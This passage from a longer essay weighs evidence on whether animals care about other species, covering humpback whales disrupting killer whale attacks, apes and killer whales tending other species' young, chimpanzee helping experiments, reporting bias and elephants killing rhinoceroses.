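Some philosophers accept that animals can be affectionate or helpful, but deny that this makes them moral. De Waal (2005), in *Morality and the Social Instincts*, argued for continuity between human morality and the social lives of other primates. Christine Korsgaard replied in *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), a book based on his lectures. She accepts that animals act intentionally, and that some pursue their purposes intelligently, but argues that their feelings and desires determine those purposes. A person can ask whether a desire gives her a good reason to act, and can then refuse to act on it. For Korsgaard, morality begins with this ability, so kindness alone would not make an ape moral.

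Mark Rowlands disagrees in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), arguing that an emotion can have moral content even if the animal cannot put that content into words or examine it. Someone who enjoys another's suffering responds to it as though it were good, without having to think "your suffering is a good thing". Similarly, an animal that is distressed by another's suffering responds to it as though it were bad. Rowlands concludes that animals can act for moral reasons, although nobody should praise or blame them for what they do. His argument applies to cruelty as well as kindness, so anyone who uses it to credit animals with compassion must accept that some could be cruel.

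Susana Monsó gives a more precise account of the minimum requirements for moral empathy. As Wrage reports it, the animal must be able to detect distress behaviour in others, and detecting it must reliably cause emotional contagion. The resulting distress must be about the other's distress, and must include an urge to comfort or help. The third condition is the important one because it distinguishes an animal that is upset that its companion is upset from one that is merely upset by the companion's behaviour, as it might be by a loud noise. Only the second animal could solve its problem by leaving.

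Wrage also answers philosophers who hold that care becomes moral only when the carer reflects on it. Human parents seldom reflect on their reasons before comforting a crying child, and few people would think better of them if they did. Basing morality on feeling is also not new. De Waal (2014) points out that Hume treated morality as a product of the emotions and considered sympathy the most important of them.

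Korsgaard's objection matters less to the hypothesis about intelligence than it first appears. The hypothesis is about whether another's distress moves an animal to help. An ape could be moved in this way without judging its own motives, and Korsgaard could accept this while denying that the ape had acted morally. If concern required such judgement, only very intelligent animals could have it, and the link with intelligence would be true by definition. Monsó's conditions allow the link to be tested, since emotional contagion occurs in chickens, geese and mice as well as in apes. But an observer still has to tell whether an animal is giving comfort or seeking it, which was the sceptic's original problem.

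### What each view predicts

The caregiving and neutral views can both be true. Parental care may explain where the wish to help comes from, while intelligence determines how well an animal acts on it. Both views conflict with the view that intelligence widens concern, and the conflict is clearest when two equally intelligent species treat other animals very differently. The sceptical view mainly predicts what will happen when researchers test simpler explanations.

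| | Intelligence widens concern | Caregiving | Neutral intelligence | Scepticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rescue of other species** | Mostly by intelligent animals, which fit their help to the victim and sometimes help adult strangers | Mostly of infants, or of animals that look or sound like them, by species that give much care to young | Wherever the rescuer has a motive, which may be hostility to the attacker; intelligence affects only skill | A simple trigger sets it off, whether or not the victim needs help |
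| **Helping by small-brained animals** | Mostly simple help for familiar members of their own species | Common where adults give much care to young | As willing as in large-brained animals, but less skilful | Stops when the helper gains no company, reward or relief |
| **Needless killing** | Rarer in intelligent species, because the victim's distress holds them back | Unrelated to intelligence; infants may be spared by adults that are ready to give care | Depends on motives such as rivalry; intelligent killers are more effective | Hunger, competition, practice or a chase response explains it without malice |
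| **Play with prey** | Rarer in intelligent species, or ends when the prey shows distress | Unrelated to intelligence; less common with infant-like prey | Found at all levels of intelligence, but more inventive in clever animals | Follows the prey's movement, not signs that it is suffering |
| **Species of similar intelligence** | Should treat other species in broadly similar ways | Differ according to how they raise their young | Differ according to diet, rivals and social life | Differ according to what triggers their responses and what they have learned |

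## Do humpback whales protect other species from killer whales?

Observers have seen humpback whales turn up at dozens of killer whale attacks on seals, sea lions and other whales, whereas most reports of a wild animal rescuing another species describe a single event. The humpbacks sometimes save the victim, but most victims die. Much of what the humpbacks do also looks more like hostility to killer whales than concern for their prey.

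### What the observers saw

The marine ecologist Robert Pitman watched humpbacks interfere with killer whales in Antarctica in 2009, then began asking other people for similar accounts. *Humpback whales interfering when mammal-eating killer whales attack other species* (Pitman, Deecke and colleagues, 2016) compiles 115 interactions between humpbacks and killer whales from 1951 to 2012. At least 54 observers supplied them, including researchers, naturalists and passengers on whale-watching boats. Of these interactions, 48 took place in Monterey Bay, California, and 27 in south-east Alaska.

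A collection like this can show what humpbacks do when they come to an attack, but not how often they hear one and stay away, because few people would report a distant whale that did nothing.

Some killer whale populations hunt mammals and others eat fish. Humpbacks approached killer whales in 41 of the interactions. In 38 of these the killer whales were mammal-eaters, and at least 33 of those groups were already attacking or feeding. The number of mammal-eaters is high partly because the researchers classed any killer whales attacking a marine mammal as mammal-eaters. Still, none of the three approaches to known or suspected fish-eaters led to a fight.

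When mammal-eating killer whales approached humpbacks, they usually attacked and seemed to target calves and other young animals. They soon left solitary adults alone. An adult humpback is about 15 metres long, and its flippers can reach 5 metres, weigh more than a tonne and carry sharp barnacles. It therefore risks little by confronting killer whales, though it loses time for feeding and rest.

Mobbing is approaching and harassing a predator instead of fleeing from it, as crows do to eagles. Pitman and colleagues counted humpbacks as mobbing if they approached mammal-eating killer whales and charged or chased them, bellowed, or slapped or slashed with their flippers or tail. By this standard, humpbacks mobbed the killer whales in at least 31 of 56 interactions during attacks. The true figure may be higher, because some accounts mention only that humpbacks were "in area". But the standard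 is also generous, because it counts any tail slap, whatever its target, and seems to include some whales that merely followed the killer whales.

The victim was another species in 28 (85 per cent) of the 33 cases where humpbacks clearly approached an attack or a kill and observers could tell whether the victim was a humpback. Across the whole collection, the other species attacked included grey whales, a minke whale, a porpoise, six species of seal and sea lion, and the ocean sunfish.

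Observers estimated that some of the humpbacks had come from up to 3.2 kilometres away, and photographs placed one whale at an attack 7.6 kilometres from where it had been feeding six hours earlier. The humpbacks also tended to stay, and the ten interactions that observers watched from start to finish lasted 59 minutes on average.

### How the attacks ended

Popular accounts often leave out what happened to the victims. Hakai Magazine's *What Humpback Whales Can Teach Us About Compassion* compares the whales to firefighters running into burning buildings, but does not mention how most attacks ended. Live Science's *Saved by the Whale! Humpbacks Play Hero When Orcas Attack* describes humpbacks travelling great distances to "interrupt and terminate" an attack, though they usually did not terminate it. The table gives the outcomes observers recorded, counted from Pitman and colleagues' list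 of events.

| Victim | Events with a kill | Events in which the victim escaped or probably escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Sea lions | 20 | 2 |
| Seals | 6 | 2 |
| Grey whales | 2 | 3 |
| Minke whale | 1 | 0 |
| Dall's porpoise | 0 | 1 |
| Unidentified, but not humpbacks | 7 | 0 |
| **All other species** | **36** | **8** |
| **Humpback whales** | **0** | **7** |

Killer whales made a kill in 36 of the 44 events involving other species (82 per cent). The share falls to 78 per cent without the seven unidentified victims, because these are usually animals that killer whales have already eaten.

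Not all of the eight escapes were rescues. Observers credited humpbacks with saving grey whales in two of them and with probably saving a Weddell seal in a third. In another, killer whales briefly tested a grey whale while a humpback swam past without getting involved. One observer also remembered several sea lions surviving because humpbacks had distracted the killer whales, but the table does not count these separately.

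The table can't show whether humpbacks fight harder for their own kind, because the victims differ too much in size. No humpback died in the seven attacks on humpbacks, but a humpback calf is large and usually has its mother beside it, while killer whales can kill a seal quickly. *Foraging behaviour and ecology of transient killer whales within a deep submarine canyon system* (McInnes, Lester and colleagues, 2024) reports how long hunts took in Monterey Bay: less than 5 minutes for a harbour seal, 10 to 20 minutes for an elephant seal, 18 to 90 minutes for a sea lion, and 1.6 to 5.3 hours for a grey whale calf.

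A humpback 3 kilometres away, swimming at 10 kilometres an hour, would take 18 minutes to reach an attack. That is too late to help a harbour seal but leaves plenty of time to help a whale calf. When humpbacks clearly approached an attack on a seal or sea lion, killer whales killed at least 13 of the prey, and at least five of those were probably dead before the humpbacks arrived.

Grey whales offer a fairer comparison because they are closer to humpbacks in size, and they escaped in three events out of five. Five events are too few to prove anything, but they fit the idea that size matters more than species. The humpbacks' record is also less perfect than it looks, because the seven attacks leave out two others in which killer whales may have killed a young humpback, in one case despite the efforts of its mother and another adult.

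Eight escapes in 44 may be no more than the prey would have managed alone. Testing this would require comparing these attacks with similar ones where no humpbacks were present.

### The Weddell seal

Pitman told Hakai Magazine that one event in 2009 convinced him something unusual was going on. Killer whales had washed a Weddell seal off an ice floe in Antarctica, and the seal swam towards a pair of humpbacks. One rolled onto its back, and the seal, which weighed about 180 kilograms, ended up on the humpback's chest between its flippers. As the killer whales came closer, the humpback arched its chest and lifted the seal out of the water. When the seal began to slip off, Pitman says, the humpback gently nudged it back with a flipper. Soon afterwards the seal scrambled off and reached another floe.

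This seal survived, but the researchers' list still counts the event as a kill, because killer whales killed three Weddell seals during it.

The nudge looks like targeted helping, since it met the seal's particular need at that moment. It also resembles what humpbacks do for calves. One mother in the collection held her calf out of the water on her back and head, and another partly raised a calf with her flippers while accompanied by another whale. The whale in Antarctica may have been treating the seal like a calf.

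The seal's own behaviour could also explain much of what Pitman saw. McInnes and colleagues watched California sea lions swim and dive close to humpbacks in three encounters while killer whales were nearby. If seals and sea lions use humpbacks for shelter, a whale can end up between predator and prey without trying to. That would not explain the nudge, but the case for deliberate help would then depend on an observer's interpretation of a single flipper movement.

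### The spillover explanation

Pitman and colleagues think that humpbacks head toward a killer whale attack before they can know what species the victim is. Mammal-eating killer whales hunt in near silence because their prey have good hearing, but they often become noisy once they attack, and they keep calling while they feed. Humpbacks sometimes arrived from much too far away to have seen the attack. Twice, observers with underwater microphones heard killer whales calling before the humpbacks appeared.

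A humpback can tell from the calls that killer whales are attacking, but probably not what they are attacking. Sometimes the prey is a humpback calf. Pitman sums up the whales' rule as "When you hear killer whales attacking, go break it up."

Such a rule could evolve if it protected enough humpbacks to outweigh the effort. The victim was another humpback in five of the 33 cases above, or about one in every 6.6 trips. If each trip takes an hour of feeding time, defending a humpback must on average be worth more than about 6.6 hours of feeding. That is a low threshold if the whale sometimes saves its own calf or a relative's. But the 33 cases are not a random sample of the attacks humpbacks hear, so the true threshold could be higher or lower.

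Helping an unrelated humpback could also benefit the helper if that whale later helped it in return. Many humpbacks go back each year to the feeding area they learned from their mothers, so neighbours are more likely than distant whales to be relatives or long-term associates. But there is little direct evidence that humpbacks favour relatives or help those that have helped them.

On this account, seals and sunfish benefit from a habit that evolved to protect humpbacks. Pitman and colleagues call this "spillover", a term Norris and Dohl used in 1980. The Conversation calls the result "inadvertent" altruism. Spillover explains how the habit could have survived, but it doesn't establish whether humpbacks feel anything for the seals.

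### When the humpbacks can see the victim

Spillover from defending humpback calves readily explains why humpbacks approach killer whales that are attacking other species. It explains less well why they stay, since they could leave once they found that the prey was, say, a sea lion. Three humpbacks spent at least 36 minutes with killer whales that were attacking an ocean sunfish, which looks nothing like a calf.

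The longest case, which involved sixteen humpbacks, took place in Monterey Bay in May 2012, when killer whales attacked a grey whale calf. Hakai Magazine's *Killer Whales Are Bullies, and Humpbacks Are Bouncers* reports that the calf was dead within 45 minutes and that its mother soon left. The humpbacks stayed for at least another seven hours. They chased the killer whales, kept them from feeding on the carcass, and sometimes ignored nearby food for hours.

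These whales had hours to discover that the victim was not a humpback, so mistaken identity cannot explain why they stayed. Pity for the calf is also a poor explanation, because the calf was dead. Some animals keep tending their own dead young, but this calf belonged to another species. Humpbacks that wanted to drive killer whales away would still have had a reason to stay, and calls from killer whales trying to feed may have kept provoking them.

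The victim's species seems to make some difference to how humpbacks respond. When the victim was another humpback, the approaching humpbacks always acted aggressively towards the killer whales. When it was another species, some attacked, some stayed at the edge as if curious, and some moved away.

However, "always" refers to only five approaches. If humpbacks mobbed at the overall rate of 55 per cent whatever the victim, they would mob in all five about one time in 20 by chance. The true rate is probably higher than 55 per cent, which would make this more likely. But if the difference is real, humpbacks do not respond to every attack in the same automatic way. The calls may bring them to the scene, and what they find there may affect how hard they fight. Those that saw a sea lion in trouble and left evidently did not care enough to help it.

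Pitman and colleagues suggest other reasons for the variation, including age, sex, personality and past encounters with killer whales. Alisa Schulman-Janiger, one of the team, told National Geographic that not all humpbacks interfere, and that many that interfere have scars from earlier killer whale attacks. One male was present at attacks on sea lions in the same Alaskan strait in 1988 and 2003, and may have interfered in them. If only certain whales take part, their histories may matter more than any trait the species shares.

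It isn't certain that humpbacks always try to help the animal under attack. In one account, based on a video, three humpbacks slapped their tails on or near a Steller sea lion 15 times during a killer whale attack, hitting it at least 10 times. Pitman reviewed the footage and concluded that the humpbacks stayed close to the sea lion and swatted only when killer whales came near. He found no confirmed contact with the carcass. Four of his co-authors watched the same footage and thought the humpbacks were trying to hit the sea lion.

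Another witness first thought a humpback was slashing at a sea lion with its flippers, then noticed that the blows came slightly late and might have been meant for the killer whales behind the sea lion. Several other observers were certain that killer whales were the targets. But experts can watch the same video and disagree about whether it shows defence or assault, so an eyewitness's description of a whale as "protective" is weak evidence of its motive.

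### Hostility or concern?

An incident off Hawaii suggests that a humpback may charge predators even when it has no victim to defend. A snorkeller was watching five false killer whales, which like killer whales sometimes attack large whales, quietly share a fish when a humpback charged into the middle of the group and scattered them.

Hostility to predators would also explain why humpbacks spent hours around a dead grey whale and mobbed killer whales over a sunfish, and why whales that interfere have scars. This fits the neutral view of intelligence, on which an animal may rescue another because it is hostile to the attacker. The killer whales were hunting for food in these encounters, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how much concern they have for other species.

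The evidence fits the caregiving view less well. Many victims look nothing like infants, and the sea lions that killer whales took in Monterey Bay were adult males. Mothers are also not the only humpbacks that interfere, as most of the 15 whales whose sex the researchers established at these encounters were male. Males sometimes help defend the calf of a female they are accompanying, though on the breeding grounds they are thought to accompany females mainly for a chance to mate. The mobbing may well stem from a habit of protecting calves, but the humpbacks do not seem to need an infant, or anything like one, to trigger it.

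A whale with a more general concern for others might also help when there is no predator to fight. *Tending the sick* describes humpbacks that may have been caring for entangled members of their own species. It surveyed recent work and found only one other detailed case in baleen whales, which filter small prey from the water and include humpbacks. In that case, a male stayed for more than four hours with another male that had died, but the researchers who described it thought his behaviour was mainly sexual.

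This evidence gives little support to the idea that intelligence widens concern. Birds, squirrels, fish and insects also mob predators, so mobbing does not require a large brain. Elephants mob lions that threaten their calves, much as humpbacks mob killer whales. In both cases, a huge animal drives off smaller hunters that are dangerous mainly to its young. Whales larger than humpbacks are not known to seek out attacking killer whales, and Pitman and colleagues suggest that the humpback's flippers may explain the difference. If so, humpbacks can rescue seals because their flippers are effective weapons, whether or not they are more intelligent or more sympathetic than other whales.

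### Playing killer whale calls to humpbacks

Pitman and colleagues propose playback experiments, in which researchers broadcast recorded calls and watch how animals respond. If killer whales' attack calls attract humpbacks, recordings of those calls should attract them even with no victim in the water. Stopping the recording as humpbacks approach would test whether killer whales can keep them from interfering by falling silent. Such silence might explain why some humpbacks lose interest on arrival.

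The closest experiments so far come from Norway, and the first took place before Pitman and colleagues published their collection. In *Predator sound playbacks reveal strong avoidance responses in a fight strategist baleen whale*, Curé, Sivle and colleagues (2015) placed a loudspeaker about 800 metres from each of eight humpbacks off Spitsbergen in summer. They played 15 minutes of calls from North Pacific killer whales, recorded while they attacked and ate mammals. The humpbacks stopped feeding and moved quickly away.

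*Indication that the behavioural responses of humpback whales to killer whale sounds* (Benti, Miller and colleagues, 2021) combined those trials with new winter trials in Norwegian fjords. In the summer trials, seven of the eight humpbacks avoided the mammal-eaters' calls, and the eighth stayed in roughly the same place. In the fjords, two humpbacks approached the mammal-eaters' calls and two avoided them. Five of six approached when the team played calls from local killer whales feeding on herring, which humpbacks also eat.

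These results are evidence against the idea that a simple reflex sends every humpback towards the sound of an attack. They do not refute the spillover explanation, because Pitman and colleagues had no reports of humpbacks approaching mammal-eating killer whales in the north-east Atlantic. The calls came from an unfamiliar population on the other side of the world, and the eight summer whales had heard naval sonar earlier, which may have made them warier. The experiment also imitated killer whales that had not yet noticed the humpback. An animal might sensibly avoid predators at that stage but still confront them during an attack.

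The herring trials show that humpbacks can also approach killer whales for food. *Escalating competition in changing seas* reports that baleen whales in Norway feed on fish that killer whales have herded together. Since 2016, observers there have increasingly seen killer whales harassing humpbacks, perhaps because the humpbacks keep taking their food. *Pilot Whales Attracted to Killer Whale Sounds* found that pilot whales also approached recordings of killer whales feeding on herring. Food cannot explain why humpbacks come to attacks on sea lions, which they don't eat. But because it can explain other approaches, an approach alone is not evidence that humpbacks want to protect another animal.

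Newer observations confirm the behaviour. In Monterey Bay, McInnes and colleagues recorded 11 interactions between humpbacks and killer whales from 2006 to 2021, mostly while the killer whales were hunting or feeding. Humpbacks approached aggressively, trumpeting, and some placed themselves between killer whales and sea lions. The two studies share an author and overlap in place and period, so they may include some of the same events. The review *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales* still describes the humpbacks' motives as puzzling, and leaves open whether they learn the behaviour from one another or inherit the tendency.

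Researchers could distinguish between the motives by playing killer whale attack calls in places where humpbacks mob killer whales, such as Monterey Bay. They could play the same calls alone, with the sounds of a distressed sea lion, and with those of a distressed humpback calf. If the humpbacks charged the loudspeaker equally often in all three conditions, the victim's distress would be having little effect on them. If they came more often or stayed longer for the sea lion than for the calls alone, that would be much better evidence of concern than any documented rescue.

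## Do apes, dolphins and elephants care for other species?

When humpbacks break up a killer whale attack, it is hard to tell what they feel for the victim, because they also have an enemy to fight. Some of the most famous reports of kindness between species involve no enemy, such as an ape picking up a stunned bird or a dolphin swimming beside a calf that isn't hers.

An ape, dolphin or elephant that appears to care for an animal of another species may understand what the other animal needs and want to provide it. But it may also be treating the other animal as its own infant, doing what humans have trained it to do, or investigating something new.

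### A bonobo with a bird and a gorilla with a child

De Waal made the story of Kuni, a female bonobo in a zoo, well known, and the Dutch newspaper Boeddhistisch Dagblad retells it. Kuni saw a starling fly into the glass of her enclosure. She picked up the stunned bird, climbed to the top of the tallest tree and carefully unfolded its wings, holding one in each hand. When she let go, the bird fell to the ground. Kuni climbed down and kept watch over it. By the end of the day it had recovered and flown away.

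Kuni opened the starling's wings, which suggests that she had noticed how birds fly. If so, she was attempting targeted helping, treating the starling as a bird rather than as a baby bonobo. Curiosity could explain the same movements, since an ape might spread a bird's wings to see how they work and drop it to see what happens. The help also suited birds in general better than this one, which was stunned and needed rest. The fall could have killed it. Her long watch is harder to explain as curiosity, but it would be stronger evidence of concern if observers knew how she treated dead birds, healthy birds and new toys.

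Eve, a siamang at the zoo in Albuquerque, gave a clearer example of misdirected parental care. Siamangs are small apes from south-east Asia. ABQ BioPark's *Too Cute! Siamang Tends to Baby Bird That Wandered into Habitat* (2026) describes how Eve held a baby bird to her chest. Megan Agena, one of her keepers, watched her groom the bird, try to nurse it and comfort it whenever it made a noise. Birds cannot suckle, so Eve was offering what a baby siamang needs. Staff soon returned the bird to its mother.

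Eve may have felt something for the bird despite that mistake. If care needs no reflection, as Wrage argues, a carer may mean well but help badly because it thinks too little. Eve's behaviour is therefore reasonable evidence of the tenderness that the caregiving view predicts, but poor evidence of understanding.

The most famous ape rescuer is Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo near Chicago. In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell into her enclosure and was hurt. Wikipedia's *Binti Jua* recounts that she tended to him. She was eight and already a mother. According to many accounts, keepers had prepared her for motherhood by teaching her to carry a doll and bring it to them. If so, she had practised something very similar to what she did with the boy. The training does not explain why she did it that day without being told to. But a small, injured child is a strong trigger for parental care,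 so her behaviour does not require any special understanding of humans.

Researchers disagree about how much apes understand even when helping their own species. Dartmouth's *Levels of Empathy in Apes and Humans* contrasts de Waal's model with one by the biologists Sonja Koski and Elisabeth Sterck, who think apes reach only the empathy of a two-year-old child and do not take another's perspective. If they are right, Kuni's treatment of the starling needs a simpler explanation.

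None of these apes took much of a risk, though chimpanzees sometimes do for one another. Chimpanzees cannot swim, yet de Waal quotes a report of an adult male that died trying to save an infant from deep water. A comparable sacrifice for another species would be much stronger evidence of concern for other species than what Kuni did for the bird.

### Adoptions by monkeys, dolphins and birds

Observers of an adoption have more time to find out whether the helper knows what it is caring for. Patrícia Izar and colleagues reported in 2006 that a group of wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil had reared an infant marmoset, a much smaller monkey, with first one female and then another acting as its mother. Pamela Carzon and colleagues described in 2019 a bottlenose dolphin in French Polynesia that raised a calf of another species, apparently a melon-headed whale, alongside her own.

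Both adopters had plenty of time to notice that the infant was unusual, so they probably didn't just mistake it for one of their own. But an animal can notice a difference and still respond as a parent. A baby marmoset clings to fur much as a baby capuchin does, and a melon-headed whale calf swims beside an adult as a dolphin calf would, so each adopter already knew how to give the care its infant needed. Capuchins also don't reliably treat other species' infants well. On one Panamanian island, young males carried off baby howler monkeys that they could not feed.

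Dolphins also hold sick or dead companions at the surface, and sailors tell stories of them doing the same for people. Among whales and dolphins, most reports of such care involve an adult, usually a female, and a dead calf that is presumably her own. *First Report of Epimeletic and Acoustic Behavior in Mediterranean Common Bottlenose Dolphins* adds two cases off the coast near Rome, in which adults supported dead calves for hours without feeding. Adults that persist in helping a calf that can no longer benefit could easily help a live calf of another species too.

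Birds do much the same with far less understanding. Reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick that has thrown their own eggs out of the nest and may grow several times their size. Other birds sometimes feed another species' chicks in a neighbouring nest. One well-known photograph shows a northern cardinal putting food into the open mouths of goldfish at the edge of a pond. An open mouth seems to be enough to trigger feeding in a parent bird that is ready to feed.

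A warbler feeding a cuckoo probably does not know that the chick is a cuckoo, so its care does not count as concern for another species, even though it works as hard as many mammals that adopt and gains nothing. Counting successful adoptions would therefore overrate the concern of small songbirds. Mammals have to meet the same standard, so an adoption supports the idea that intelligence widens concern only if the adopter changes its care to suit a need that its own young do not have.

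### Killer whales with pilot whale calves

In August 2021 Marie-Thérèse Mrusczok saw a killer whale with a very small calf while working as a spotter on a whale-watching boat off western Iceland. The crew thought the calf was a killer whale, according to Live Science's *Orca appears to adopt (or abduct) a baby pilot whale*, but Mrusczok recognised it as a long-finned pilot whale. *First account of apparent alloparental care of a long-finned pilot whale calf* (Mrusczok, Zwamborn and colleagues, 2023) describes the case as the first record of a killer whale caring for another species.

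A female killer whale named Sædís cared for a pilot whale calf. The calf swam close beside her in what biologists call the echelon position, where her slipstream helped to carry it. This position saves a calf energy at the adult's expense. Dalhousie University's *Killer whale observed caring for pilot whale in remarkable first* (2023) reports that the calf looked emaciated, and that researchers did not see Sædís with a calf of her own between 2011 and 2022.

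*Interactions Between Killer Whales (Orcinus orca) and Neonate Long‐Finned Pilot Whales* (Baumgartner, Selbmann and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail two later sightings off southern Iceland. The groups contained different killer whales each time, so this behaviour is not just one animal's habit.

| | August 2021 | June 2022 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Killer whales present** | 3 | 11 | 8 |
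| **Time watched** | 21 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| **What looked like care** | Calf swam beside Sædís | Calf sometimes swam beside a killer whale, and others seemed to nudge it upwards | Calf swam beside an adult female, and a killer whale lifted it out of the water |
| **What did not** | Sædís may have taken it from its mother | Calf often slapped its tail when nudged | Calf swam ahead of the group, perhaps to get away |
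| **Afterwards** | No calf with Sædís the next year | Observers never saw the calf again | Calf gone the next morning |

The killer whales may have been caring for the calves, playing with them or using them for hunting practice, and different members of a group may have been doing different things. They were probably not hunting the calves for food, since most of the whales in the two later groups seem to have specialised in eating fish, and observers saw no serious injuries on the calves. Killer whales in the North Pacific also lift porpoises, push them and swim beside them while harassing them, sometimes to death, so none of these movements is a reliable sign of kindness.

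The calves could not have lived long without milk. In Scientific American's *Friend or Food*, Baumgartner said she would not call the relationships adoptions, because they seemed brief and none of the females was producing milk. Even if one of these killer whales understood that a newborn needs milk, she could not have provided it. But if she found the calf with its mother, she could have left it there.

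The most important missing fact is therefore how the calves came to be with the killer whales. If Sædís found a lost calf, she gave a dying animal some company and an easier swim, but if she took it from a pilot whale group, she probably caused its death. When observers saw her group near pilot whales again, its movements were unlike any they had recorded between the two species, and Mrusczok and colleagues suggest that the killer whales may have been trying to get another calf. A female that badly wanted an infant might do that without any concern for what happened to it.

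### Chimpanzees that hand objects to people

Experimenters can compare how an animal treats someone who needs help with how it treats someone who does not, as in the sanctuary study that de Waal described. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (2007), Warneken, Hare and colleagues tested 36 chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary and 36 children aged 18 months. Poachers had orphaned the chimpanzees, which spent their days in a forest and returned in the evening to be fed.

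In each trial, two experimenters struggled over a wooden stick. The second man won and put it in a hallway, out of the first man's reach but within the chimpanzee's. The first man then either stretched his arm towards the stick or only looked at it. He also either held up a piece of banana to trade for the stick or offered nothing. This gave four conditions, with nine chimpanzees in each and ten trials per chimpanzee. The children had a similar test, in which a woman lost her pen.

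Chimpanzees handed over the stick more often when the man reached for it, but offering a banana made no difference. Of the 18 chimpanzees that saw him reach, 12 helped at least once, compared with 16 of 18 children. In 72 trials with nobody in the hallway, chimpanzees picked up the stick 39 times but put it back outside only five times, so they were not simply in the habit of putting sticks there.

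The children needed less prompting. For the first 30 seconds the experimenter concentrated on the object, and after that he called the subject by name and looked back and forth between the subject and the object. Children gave 77 per cent of their help in the first 30 seconds. Chimpanzees gave 47 per cent of theirs in that time, so about half of their help came after something close to a direct request.

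In a second experiment, the stick was in a raceway 2.5 metres up. The chimpanzees that had helped before still fetched it without a reward, but about as often whether or not the man reached for it. Warneken and colleagues think the chimpanzees remembered that he wanted it, but the animals might equally have formed a habit of giving him sticks. The experiment shows that they would make some effort to fetch the stick, but it does not repeat the earlier evidence that they were responding to his need.

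The main objection is still that keepers may have rewarded the chimpanzees for handing things over. Warneken and colleagues concede this, although the man had never fed or tested them. The banana's lack of effect doesn't rule this out, because a rewarded habit can continue for a while after the rewards stop.

To rule out past rewards for giving things to humans as the explanation, the team gave nine chimpanzees a new task in which they could release a chain so that another chimpanzee could open a door to food. They released it more often when the other chimpanzee was trying that door. Over five trials, the release rate rose from 67 to 89 per cent when help was useful and fell from 56 to 39 per cent when it was not. Past rewards cannot explain this, but the recipient was a chimpanzee, so the experiment least open to that objection did not test help for another species.

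Earlier experiments found that capuchins returned objects to people for a reward, whether or not anyone was reaching for them. Chimpanzees responded to the reaching and ignored the reward. This is what we would expect if more intelligent animals showed more concern for other species, but a man who cannot reach a stick is in little distress, if any. Chimpanzees may be better than capuchins at recognising what people are trying to do, and may enjoy seeing them succeed, without being more troubled by their distress.

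### Killer whales that offer food to people

Wild killer whales sometimes offer food to people, even though they have no keepers to reward them for it. *Testing the waters* (Towers, Visser and Prigollini, 2025) describes 34 cases from four oceans. The people were on boats in 21 cases, in the water in 11 and on shore in two. The whales offered 18 species, including six fish, five mammals, two birds and a seaweed.

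Popular Science's *Wild orcas will sometimes offer food to humans* explains that an encounter counted only if the whale approached people of its own accord and dropped an item in front of them. The researchers interviewed witnesses and checked any photographs or video. In all but one case, the whale then waited to see what would happen. Ronald reports in *Orcas are bringing humans gifts of food* that people took the food only four times and threw it back in three of those. In two cases, people returned an item to the sea and the whales put it in front of them again.

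Waiting and trying again suggest that the whales meant people to have the food, or at least to do something with it. Towers and his co-authors suggest that the cases may represent altruism towards another species. They also discuss several other motives:

- **Exploration.** The whales may be finding out how people react. A young female once released a dead seabird in front of an underwater camera that Towers had set up, paused, and then swallowed the bird again.
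- **Social habit.** Killer whales share food with one another and may extend the custom to people. A large kill often leaves more than they can eat, so an offer costs them little.
- **Play.** The researchers largely discount this because whales of all ages made offers. That is a weak reason, since adult animals also play.
- **Manipulation.** Captive killer whales have used dead prey as bait to catch other animals. There is no record of a wild one killing a person, however, and a whale trying to lure someone would hardly need to wait for a reaction and then leave.

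Exploration best explains the details, including the camera and why most whales took their food back. But even a sincere gift would not be good evidence of concern as defined here, because the people were not hungry or in distress, and nothing suggests that the whales thought they were. Researchers could compare how often whales drop food in front of occupied boats, empty boats and floating logs. If the presence of people made no difference, generosity would be an unlikely motive.

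### How selective reporting misleads

Towers told OPB (2025), Oregon's public broadcaster, that wild killer whales "typically ignore me", and he told the Star-Telegram (*Orcas seen giving food to humans, study says*) that offers of food are very rare. Nobody knows how many meetings between whales and people passed without an offer in the same 20 years, and those meetings are easy to forget when reading only about the 34 cases.

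A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose apes in zoos come across small wild animals 10,000 times. They help the animal in 20 encounters, hurt it in 60 and ignore it in the rest. Keepers report half of the kind acts, because visitors enjoy them, a tenth of the harmful ones and one in a thousand of the remaining encounters.

| What the ape does | Encounters | Share reported | Reports |
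|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 20 | 1 in 2 | 10 |
| Hurts | 60 | 1 in 10 | 6 |
| Takes no notice | 9,920 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | **about 26** |

Help occurred in 0.2 per cent of encounters but makes up about 38 per cent of the reports, even though no keeper has lied or misremembered anything. Worse, readers would conclude that apes help small animals more often than they hurt them, when harm was three times as common.

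The ratio of kind to harmful acts in the reports equals the true ratio multiplied by how many times likelier people are to report a kind act than a harmful one. Here the true ratio is 20 to 60, or one third, and people are five times as likely to report kindness, so the ratio in the reports is five thirds. Collecting more reports in the same way would only make people more confident in the same wrong answer. De Waal, for example, has hundreds of cases of animals helping one another. These show that chimpanzees can help in many ways, but not how often they fail to help, because the collection includes only helpful acts.

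People don't report every species in the same way, so the bias can also change how species rank for kindness. Tourists pay to watch dolphins, zoo visitors film apes, and several of the food offers in Towers's collection were made to the study's own authors, who spend much of their lives near killer whales. Few people spend a day watching wild rats for signs of kindness to other species. The animals with the largest brains are often the ones people most like to watch, so a link between intelligence and reported kindness could appear even if all species were equally kind.

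### Elephants that killed rhinoceroses

Elephants killed dozens of rhinoceroses in two South African reserves. *Killing of black and white rhinoceroses by African elephants in Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park* (Slotow, Balfour and Howison, 2001) reports 58 white and five black rhinoceroses killed by elephants in ten years, mostly by tusk wounds to the shoulder and chest. This count does not rely on selected anecdotes, because scouts regularly patrolled the whole reserve and noted the cause of death of every carcass they found within a week. *Role of delinquent young "orphan" male elephants in high mortality* (Slotow and van Dyk, 2001) pieces together historical records from Pilanesberg National Park and estimates that elephants killed up to 49 rhinoceroses there.

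Elephants do not eat rhinoceroses, and the victims included females and young as well as adult males. Most deaths at Hluhluwe-Umfolozi occurred within a kilometre of a river, so some fights may have begun over access to water. Even so, these elephants killed far more rhinoceroses than elephants in ordinary populations do.

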